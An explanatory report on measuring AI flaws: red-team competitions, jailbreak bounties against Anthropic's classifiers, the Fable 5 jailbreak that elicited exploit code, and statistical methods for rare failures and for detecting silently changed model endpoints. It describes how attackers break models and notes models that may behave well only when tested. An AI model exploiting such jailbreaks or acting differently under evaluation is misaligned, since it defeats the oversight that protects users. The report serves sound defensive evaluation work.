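Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attack, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less. But the averages include many failed attempts by beginners, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than the average.

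The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 also looks less reassuring when the results are counted by scenario. The model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them. Someone deciding which jobs are safe to give the agent would find the scenario results more useful than the overall rate, which helps in estimating how much work an attack takes.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended. The models therefore remained vulnerable throughout, but the count doesn't show how many different weaknesses people found, because it includes reworded versions of the same attack. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, 63 were nearly identical and had all been written by one participant. Together, those 63 worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

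Rerunning the sample gave better evidence of which findings to take seriously. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen almost never worked on Anthropic's two strongest models. A developer could use this to rank reports, because an attack that beats the most resistant model probably also threatens its competitors. Many attacks also failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the model they had originally broken, so one success is weak evidence of how often an attack works.

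In the same reruns, the sampled attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests progress between versions. Part of the difference may come from how the test was built, because the sample included some attacks that participants had developed against 2.5 Pro but none that they had developed against 3 Pro.

Gray Swan has since turned the competition into a series, which brings it closer to continuous testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for indirect attacks on the harnesses that companies actually use to run their agents, which removes one of the main limits of the earlier competitions. Reflection, a sponsor of the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge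 of its kind.

Each round uses new scenarios and the latest models. That keeps participants from relying on old attacks, but a lower success rate could then come from either stronger models or harder scenarios.

### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers in two public-facing ways that gave different results. These classifiers learn from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the first test, Anthropic invited selected people to attack a prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. In the second, which was open to anyone, one entrant did. Sharma and colleagues and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) give the details:

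| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week, February 3 to 10, 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| System | A prototype that refused many harmless requests | Apparently a later version that refused far fewer |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
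| Reward | Up to $15,000 | $55,000 paid in all |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak |

Nobody in the invited bounty got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, the best participant got answers to six. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a mistake in the surrounding software. The system continued to show up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this mistake.

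In the public demonstration, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it could have reported that nobody passed all eight questions.

Several things changed besides the size of the crowd, so the larger crowd may not explain the difference. The later system probably allowed more requests through, since Anthropic had worked to reduce unnecessary refusals. The questions were fewer and covered a narrower subject. On the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, which may have attracted stronger testers or persuaded others to continue.

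The demonstration also drew no more total effort than the invited bounty. By Anthropic's estimates, participants spent about 11 hours each in the demonstration and about 26 in the invited bounty. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the demonstration's first question, so more people may have tried it, and their average time may have been lower.

Chance could also explain the difference. If the two systems were equally hard to break and a single universal jailbreak was equally likely to turn up in any of the roughly 8,400 hours of testing, it would turn up during the demonstration 44% of the time. To test whether crowd size matters, an organiser would have to give the same system and questions to a small group with many hours per person and a large group with few hours per person, and repeat the comparison several times.

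Research on software bounties gives another reason to expect new participants to help. Maillart and colleagues studied public bounty programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017) and found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same program falls quickly. Larger rewards do little to offset this, so researchers tend to move to newly launched programmes where easy bugs remain. A company that wants new findings therefore needs new participants, since paying the same ones more is unlikely to be enough.

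The pattern probably also applies to AI models, because people have favourite methods and use them first. Gray Swan's largest group of near-identical attacks came from a single person, and the competition might have missed that method without that person. But a model can change between rounds, which gives experienced testers something new to attack.

### Using a bounty to compare safeguards

A bounty can also show whether a safeguard has improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how many serious failures testers found per query in several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. A failure was serious if one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

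Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older design. Four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours' work. A new classifier, which read each answer together with the request that led to it, had 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries. Only one attack against it got the model to answer every question, and that attack took 100 hours to find.

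Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the new classifier was more than twice as robust per query. The results support this only weakly, because there were just 15 failures across both classifiers. If both were equally hard to break and the failures fell at random among all the queries, the new one would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The rate also depends on the testers' skill and on how many queries they use to refine one attack. The bounty results alone would not establish that the new classifier is more robust, but there is a good technical reason to expect that it is. It can recognise coded answers that make sense only when read alongside the request.

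Anthropic then developed a cheaper version in two stages. In the bounty, testers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries, and no single attack got the model to answer every question in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty accurately measured what its participants could do, but more capable attackers were available.

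This is one of the clearest cases for using both designs. The bounty gave Anthropic many attempts to count and compare, and the specialists found a failure that none of those attempts had exposed. In over 1,700 hours of later testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Given the experience with the two-stage version, that result should be treated as a measure of how hard the system is to break rather than as proof that no such jailbreak exists.

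### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Outsiders also find flaws without any bounty, and the consequences can be much greater. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected partners. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

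According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, before sending the order, officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that day, said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

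Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It reported that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. By this account, the researchers had found a real gap in the safeguards but gained nothing they could not have got from other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

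The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The 99% figure applies only to that method, so it is weak evidence about other ways to get the same help from the model.

The dispute was partly about severity, since AI companies and governments had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon finding justified a warning, a repair or a suspension. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Assessors would consider how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could learn of it.

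A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because ordinary scanning tools can detect the vulnerability.

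Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that finding would probably score 0 too. This is a reason for people other than developers to help set the scale, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Because the scale compares models with existing tools, a harmful ability can also score lower just because competing models acquire it, even if attackers can then do more damage overall. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a bounty platform, where researchers can report suspected hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

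### Costs and gaps

Software companies have good evidence that bounties can be worth the money. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounty payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 vulnerabilities in Chrome, and Mozilla paid $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. The bounties accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities listed as fixed in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's. The researchers concluded that both programmes compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security staff.

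Each of those payments was for a defect that an engineer could locate and fix. A developer that receives 8,000 successful attacks on AI agents cannot fix them one at a time, and may not know how many separate weaknesses they represent. The average of $1,160 for a Chrome vulnerability is therefore not directly comparable with the $3 for a successful attack in Gray Swan's 2025 competition. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who handle the reports.

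Reviewing submissions can cost more than the prizes. Participants in the late 2025 competition submitted 67,634 attempts. At five minutes each, reviewing them by hand would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Automatic judging makes such an event possible, but people still have to check disputed cases and decide which successful attacks warrant a fix. Language models add to this work in programmes that accept free-form reports, because a plausible but false report now takes far less time to write than to disprove.

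Coverage is uneven because participants follow their own interests and skills. In its competition, Gray Swan hid the models' names and varied their order to encourage even coverage, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each. But the company could not make people spend equal time on every scenario. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in most models to make the comparison fairer, so the results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

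Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from a closed bounty. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5 required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their prompts and findings. Such secrecy is easy to justify for biological weapons, but it lets the company decide whether the public learns that someone won. A company could reduce the problem by publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent, the number of confirmed reports and the time it took to fix the reported flaws, none of which would help an attacker.

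Flaws that no reward covers are harder to deal with. Anthropic's classifier bounty would not have paid anyone for discovering that a model flattered users or recommended a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. Jailbreak bounties also don't reward people for finding what a repair has broken. A programmer who collected a hundred harmless requests that Fable 5's new classifier had blocked would have useful evidence about the system, but could not submit it as a jailbreak.

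## How much testing is needed to find a rare flaw

Audits and bounties differ in cost, access and skill, but they can be compared by how many chances each gives a flaw to appear, as long as the count accounts for testers who keep trying the same idea and models that change between tests.

### The chance of seeing a flaw once

Suppose the flaw appears in each attempt, or trial, with probability p. The probability that it does not appear is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)^n in n independent trials. The chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

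If a flaw appears once in 10,000 trials on average, a test with 2,000 trials has about an 18% chance of finding it. Testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance.

| Trials | Flaw appears 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| 30,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |

If the 2,000 trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.15%, or 1,500 failures a day in a service with a million conversations a day. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of trials and p is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress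 Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure rate to turn test results into expected failures.

Drug safety specialists apply the rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the result can make a side effect look more common than it is. The 0.15% is a ceiling, so the true rate may be far lower or zero. The ceiling also depends on the confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the ceiling rises to 0.23%.

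Tests of about this size that find no failures are common in AI safety work. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 0.11%.

Measuring how often a flaw occurs takes much more testing than seeing it once. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, at 95% confidence, testers need roughly 100 failures. For a flaw that appears once in 10,000 trials, that means about a million trials.

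### What the failure rate refers to

The value of p depends on what counts as a failure, so the choice of definition can change how large the gap between two models looks. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares a strict definition, which covers only harmful answers, with broader ones that add failures to refuse and incoherent text. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced incoherent text in 6.1% of answers, while Google's Gemma almost never did. But Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of answers, substantially more often than GPT-OSS.

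The amount of testing needed also depends on which prompts the testers choose. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often users will meet them. People looking for faults pick difficult cases, so their failure rate is usually higher than the rate in ordinary use. Suppose half the test prompts belong to a risky type on which the model fails 4% of the time, and it never fails on the rest. The failure rate in the test is 2%. If only 1% of real questions are of the risky type, users experience a rate of 0.04%. Testers can correct for this difference if they know how common each type is in ordinary use, but outsiders seldom have the usage data.

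For the same reason, the number of flaws found through a bounty is a poor measure of a product's reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use, on average. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Likewise, an AI company may help its users less by fixing 100 obscure jailbreaks than by fixing one common mistake.

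### Why more testers can help

The detection formula assumes independent trials, but one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. If one method fails, a slight variation of it will probably fail too. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, who often share opinions. They correct for it with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

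The effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per tester, and r is the correlation between the results of one tester's attempts. An r of 0 means that one attempt's result doesn't help predict the next, and an r of 1 means that all of a tester's attempts have the same result.

If 1,000 testers make ten attempts each, with an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 10,000 / 5.5, or about 1,800 trials. If ten testers make 1,000 attempts each at the same correlation, it is 10,000 / 500.5, or about 20 trials. For a flaw that appears once in 1,000 trials, the detection formula gives the large group an 84% chance of finding it and the small group a 2% chance.

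More attempts by the same people hardly change this, because at a correlation of 0.5 one tester can never contribute more than two effective trials. The small group would do much better at a correlation of 0.05, with about 200 effective trials against 6,900 for the large one. An organiser could estimate the correlation from its logs by checking how much more similar one tester's results are to each other than to other testers' results.

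These numbers are only a rough guide to who will find a flaw. The formula calculates how precisely a sample measures a rate, but the chance of seeing at least one failure also depends on how the failures cluster. The comparison also treats all testers as equally skilled. If only a chemist would recognise a dangerous error in an answer, 1,000 amateurs may have no chance of reporting it, while a team of ten that includes a chemist may find it in an afternoon. A large group is also less varied than it looks if its testers share methods.

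Automated tests need the same correction. Zhao points out that responses may share a user, a set of retrieved documents or a route through the provider's servers, so 2,000 of them can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials. Similarly, if an evaluator runs 20 prompts 100 times each and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers provide only about as much information as 40 independent trials. Adding new prompts would help more than repeating the same ones more often.

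### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two teams that work separately can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five flaws appear on both lists. The first team found five of the second team's 15 flaws, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, the total would be about 60. Together the teams found 30 different flaws, so about 30 would remain undiscovered.

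The estimated total is very uncertain because the overlap is so small. It would have been 100 with three shared flaws and about 38 with eight.

The estimate is also usually too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If the five shared flaws were so obvious that any team would find them, then the teams found 15 and ten hard flaws, respectively, with none in common. With 300 hard flaws to find, the teams would have none in common about 60% of the time. The true total could easily be 305 instead of the estimated 60, because the obvious flaws made the first team's search look more thorough than it was.

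Other mistakes raise the estimate. If the teams agree to divide the work, one testing medical advice and the other computer security, they will find few of the same flaws, even if together they find nearly all of them. The measured overlap also falls if an organiser counts two wordings of one jailbreak as different flaws.

### Testing over a year

A thorough audit still becomes less useful as the provider changes the model. If the provider makes changes at random times, at an average rate of c a year, the chance that it still serves the audited version after t years is e^(−ct). On average, the audited version is in use for a share (1 − e^(−c))/c of the first year after the audit.

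*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports suspected changes at rates of 0.8 and 2.2 a year for two monitored providers. At 0.8 changes a year, the audited version would be in use for an average of 69% of the year after the audit, with a 45% chance of still being in use at the end of it. At 2.2 changes a year, those figures fall to 40% and 11%. Many changes are harmless, so an old audit may remain broadly right, but confirming this requires testing the new version.

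Suppose a change makes the model worse and nobody corrects it. If the change is equally likely to happen on any day, annual audits that always detect it will find it six months later on average, and monthly audits about two weeks later.

Auditors could also spread the same number of trials over the year. The table compares 2,000 trials in one annual audit with five or six trials every day, assuming that the trials are independent and that a single failure is enough to reveal the flaw:

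| Flaw | One annual audit | Trials every day |
|---|---|---|
| Appears 1 time in 100, permanent | 6 months on average | 18 days on average |
| Appears 1 time in 10,000, permanent | About 5 years on average | About 5 years on average |
| Appears 1 time in 100, lasts 34 days | 9% chance of detection | 85% chance of detection |

Spreading out the trials helps a lot with finding common flaws and temporary ones, such as Anthropic's longest-lasting change to Claude Code in 2026, which remained for 34 days. It doesn't help with finding a very rare permanent flaw, because the tester still needs 10,000 trials on average and runs only 2,000 a year. The tester can find such a flaw sooner only by running more trials or choosing them better.

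### The cost of checking every day

A single failure reveals a change only if the old version never failed in that way. Usually the old version failed that way sometimes, and the evaluator has to decide whether the new one does so more often. When nothing has changed, a conventional significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Run daily, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year, with a better than even chance of at least one in the first two weeks.

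An evaluator could demand stronger evidence each day, but would then take longer to notice real changes. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a method that lets an auditor check after every result while limiting the total risk of a false alarm. They developed it to find out whether a model treats two groups of people equally, but the same approach can compare the failure rates of two versions of a model:

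1. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the two versions have different failure rates.
2. Before each pair of trials, one on each version, she chooses a stake between −0.5 and 0.5, using only the results so far. A positive stake is a bet that the new version fails more often.
3. A failure scores 1 and a success scores 0. She multiplies her money by 1 + stake × (new score − old score).
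4. She raises the alarm if her money reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, this is $20.

With a stake of 0.5, her money grows by half when only the new version fails and falls by half when only the old one does. It stays the same when both fail or neither does. If the versions have the same failure rate, a gain and a loss are equally likely, and she breaks even on average. Eight gains and no losses would take her from $1 to $25.63 and set off the alarm.

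The limit on false alarms comes from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. It implies that someone who starts a fair game with $1, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Because this limit covers the entire game, the auditor can check the results every day and stop at any time, and the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is still at most 5%.

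Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and insurance data, and compared it with running a conventional test on each new batch of results. Without a correction for repeated testing, the conventional approach raised far too many false alarms. When they corrected for this by halving the permitted error rate with each new batch, the conventional approach usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness. Betting also did better than the corrected approach when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

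Small differences still take a long time to detect. The number of results needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference makes the test take about four times as long. The method will eventually detect a lasting difference of any size, but it may miss a brief one. To compare two versions this way, an outside evaluator must collect the old version's answers while that version is still available.

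Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied a betting-based test to three open language models in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They retrained each model to remove its safety training, saved ten checkpoints during the process, and compared the toxicity of each checkpoint's answers with the original model's. For Meta's Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered checkpoints almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and larger changes took only hundreds. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The evaluator can also set a tolerance so that small changes do not trigger an alarm.

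A toxicity score is unusually easy to monitor because every answer, even a mild one, provides some information. When a flaw appears only once in 10,000 answers, each answer without it provides almost no information, and testing by betting cannot reduce the number of trials needed to see the flaw.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from a test that finds no failures if they know how close each answer came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a particular question will produce a bad answer, even if the model answered it safely in the test. One question might have a one in a million chance of a bad answer and another a one in a hundred chance. They use the riskiest questions in a small test to predict the risk from the worst question in a much larger set.

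In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions produces a bad answer 1 time in 10,000 (10^−4), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1 time in 1,000 (10^−3). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 4 to 3, which is three-quarters of its previous value. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in questions, it becomes 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for 100,000, so the riskiest question would produce a bad answer about 1 time in 180 and 1 time in 50, respectively. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in each test.

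The main experiment used 100,000 generated questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and was then compared with the measured result. Across these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share rose to 86% when 900 questions were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

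The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A developer who receives an underestimate may release a model that is more dangerous than expected.

The main experiment measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which researchers can calculate quickly from the model's log-probabilities. That measure understates the real risk because a model can give harmful information in many other words. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and looked for any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about when the worst question would produce such an answer more than half the time.

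They also assume that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test. A company can make this more likely by drawing test questions from past conversations, but people may use a new model for new purposes. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, whereas popular models answer billions a day. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested its own models, with access that outside evaluators often lack.

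Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rare failure rates by creating a version of the model that fails often. They start with two versions, one from before and one from after training meant to suppress the failure. They then mathematically reverse the effect of that training and push it further in the opposite direction. They measure the new version's failures and use the probabilities of the failing answers to calculate how often the two original versions would fail.

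In one test, the model had to compare two secret codes without revealing information through the time it took. Two thousand trials usually showed no failure for either version of the model. Direct testing needed a few hundred thousand trials to show that training had made the failure rarer. The new method scored about 1,000 answers and ran a preliminary scan that took little compute. In 37 of 41 comparisons, its estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

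But all the experiments used short programming tasks and one small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of the worst estimates was 12% of the measured rate, and another was five times too high. The method also requires the token probabilities of both versions, so an outsider with an ordinary account could not use it on a commercial model.

### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The detection formula assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of success. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker can use each failed attempt to improve the next.

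Suppose a prompt breaks a model only if it has four features, and each appears independently in one random prompt in ten. Someone who tries prompts at random will need 10,000 attempts on average. But suppose the model's replies reveal when a prompt has one of the features. An attacker can then find the four features one at a time, with about ten attempts for each, or about 40 in total. A test with 30,000 random prompts could accurately measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and still be badly misleading about how many attempts that attacker would need.

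Attackers can also copy each other, and reused attacks quickly broke most agents in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Once someone publishes a working attack, even an unskilled person can succeed on the first try, so the earlier failure rate no longer predicts how often the model will fail.

A service with a million conversations a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about 100 failures a day. If 1,000 people tried a published jailbreak that worked half the time, they would add 500 more. Random testing could not have predicted those 500, because they depend on whether someone finds the jailbreak, how many people copy it and how soon the provider blocks it.

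## Checking that the tested model is the one users get

All these calculations assume that testers and users have the same model and that it behaves the same way for both. Otherwise, the results of even a well-designed, correctly scored test may not apply to the product people use. The provider may change the model after the test, or may have given evaluators a different version from the one it released. Even an identical model may behave differently during a test because it detects that it is being tested.

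Statistical checks can detect a later change to the model with little effort, and they can sometimes reveal that users are getting a different version from the one tested. They cannot detect a model that behaves well only in tests, because users get the same model that was tested.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Providers serve models at endpoints, the addresses to which users' programs send requests. Many endpoints have a fixed version name, which suggests that the model will stay the same, but customers cannot check this directly. Chauvin and colleagues monitor an endpoint by repeatedly sending it the letter "x" and asking for a one-token reply. They record the log-probabilities that the endpoint returns for the most likely tokens and ignore which token the model picks.

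The prompt can be this simple because most modifications, such as fine-tuning, alter nearly all of a model's weights and so slightly change its answers to everything. The difficulty is that the log-probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed, since servers process requests in varying groups and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages from two periods:

1. Collect N replies in each period.
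2. For each token i, calculate its average log-probability in the first period, aᵢ, and in the second, bᵢ. If a reply omits a token that other replies include, use the lowest log-probability in that reply.
3. Calculate S, the average of |aᵢ − bᵢ| over all the tokens.
4. Mix the 2N replies together, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

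In this invented example, there are two tokens and four replies in each period:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| First period | −0.9, −1.0, −1.0, −1.1 | −1.9, −2.0, −2.0, −2.1 |
| Average | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Second period | −1.3, −1.4, −1.4, −1.5 | −1.6, −1.7, −1.7, −1.8 |
| Average | −1.4 | −1.7 |

The averages differ by 0.4 for token A and 0.3 for token B, so S is 0.35. In ordinary probabilities, A fell from about 37% to 25% and B rose from about 14% to 18%. There are 70 ways to split eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.35, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. An auditor working at the 5% level would conclude that the endpoint had changed. With three replies in each period, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10, so even a huge change would not be significant at the 5% level.

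To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models with publicly downloadable weights. The overall AUC was 0.915. AUC is the probability that S is higher when the model has changed than when it has not, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, but had more trouble with a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. It reliably detected the deletion of about one in a thousand weights, while a test that used multiple-choice algebra questions detected deletions only when they reached one in 16.

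Hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, so Chauvin and colleagues could afford to monitor 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They had no record of when real changes happened, so they used a much stricter rule than a 5% p-value, one that the change in the worked example would not have met. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next 24, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely.

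Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose names a customer might expect to refer to one fixed set of weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 6.9 combined years of monitoring. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year for changes large enough to meet the threshold.

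When Chauvin and colleagues asked the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A high S shows that something changed, but not whether the change did any harm. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. Such a monitor could also miss a harmful change, because a provider could weaken a safety filter outside the model without affecting the reply to "x". It would also have missed the Claude Code changes of 2026, which did not affect the API.

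Averages can also hide rare faults. When Anthropic's servers were misrouting 0.8% of requests, a day of hourly samples would have had about an 18% chance of including at least one misrouted request, assuming every request was equally likely to be misrouted. Even if one was included, a single odd reply would hardly change the average of 24 replies.

The method also needs log-probabilities, which only 164 of 710 working endpoints returned on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Even those endpoints can become harder to monitor. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider could also hide a change by recognising the repeated "x" and answering it from the old model, though others might notice the resulting inconsistencies.

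### Tests that need only text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that works on any endpoint that returns text. The auditor collects ten answers to each of about 25 prompts from the endpoint and compares them with a reference set collected the same way. For an open-weight model, the reference set can come from the official weights running on the auditor's own computers. For a closed model, it has to come from the same endpoint at an earlier date, so an evaluator who wants to check for changes later must save such a set during the evaluation.

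The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. It adds the average number of matches between two reference answers to the average between two endpoint answers, then subtracts twice the average between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If the models are the same, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If the averages are 12, 14 and 9, the result is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. The auditor can then get a p-value by shuffling the answers, as in log-probability tracking.

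In simulations, the test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%. These included quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It nearly always detected when a different model had replaced the expected one, but the rate fell to about three-quarters for closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

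Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta published, when fewer than one false alarm was expected. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two companies had disclosed optimisations that would alter a model's answers.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. In one example, given the start of a paragraph about a book of film interviews, all three published samples from Perplexity named the same publisher and year, while those from the official weights varied. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the official Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results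 before publication.

A large statistical distance between two endpoints does not necessarily mean that one gives worse answers. On coding problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints.

Measures of style can give a better idea of what has changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary in large sets of generated reviews, news stories and tweets. These features could be used to tell language models apart, but the comparison used 2,000 reviews from each OpenAI model. Telling two models apart is also easier than noticing a small update to the same model.

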